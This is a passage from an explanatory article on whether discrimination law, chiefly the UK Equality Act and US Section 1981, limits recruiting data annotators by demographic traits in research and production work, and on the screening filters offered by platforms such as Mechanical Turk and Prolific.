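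British law protects more self-employed people. The Equality Act 2010 covers anyone with a "contract personally to do work", and in 2018 the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that protected a plumber whose contract called him self-employed. But in 2011, in a dispute over a contract requiring arbitrators from one religious community, the same court decided under an earlier law that arbitrators were independent professionals and so not protected. Crowd workers have to do tasks themselves, which favours protection, but they choose their own tasks and hours, which counts against it. No British court appears to have decided whether annotators are protected.

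Where the Equality Act applies, a client can still require a trait if the work calls for it and the requirement is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. A client who wants to record how Muslim women judge posts about Muslim women has a reasonable case for recruiting them. Recruiting only women on the grounds that they label more accurately would be harder to justify, because women and men matched the expert about equally often.

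### A study or a production job

Researchers routinely recruit by demographics, and a study of how women judge sexism needs women. In the United States, federally funded research on people generally needs approval from an ethics board, which must check that the selection of participants is "equitable". A company buying labels for its product usually faces no such review.

Calling a job research doesn't exempt it from discrimination law. Section 1981 has no general exception for studies, and a paid study may well involve a contract. Research differs from production mainly in its justification for selecting workers by demographics. A study's purpose is often to compare groups, which makes the trait necessary, while a production team usually wants good labels and may be able to get them another way. Research data can also easily end up in production, because a company can train a commercial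 classifier on a dataset that researchers collected and published.

### What the platforms permit

The platforms have made demographic screening easy. Mechanical Turk has charged extra for filters such as gender, age and political leaning, and Prolific lets researchers choose participants by sex, ethnicity, nationality and many other self-reported traits. Prolific has also told researchers to use its filters or a separate paid screening survey, so that they don't turn people away unpaid halfway through a study. This keeps excluded workers from wasting time, but they still miss out on the task. Using a platform's filter can still be unlawful if the client has no valid reason for selecting people by that trait.
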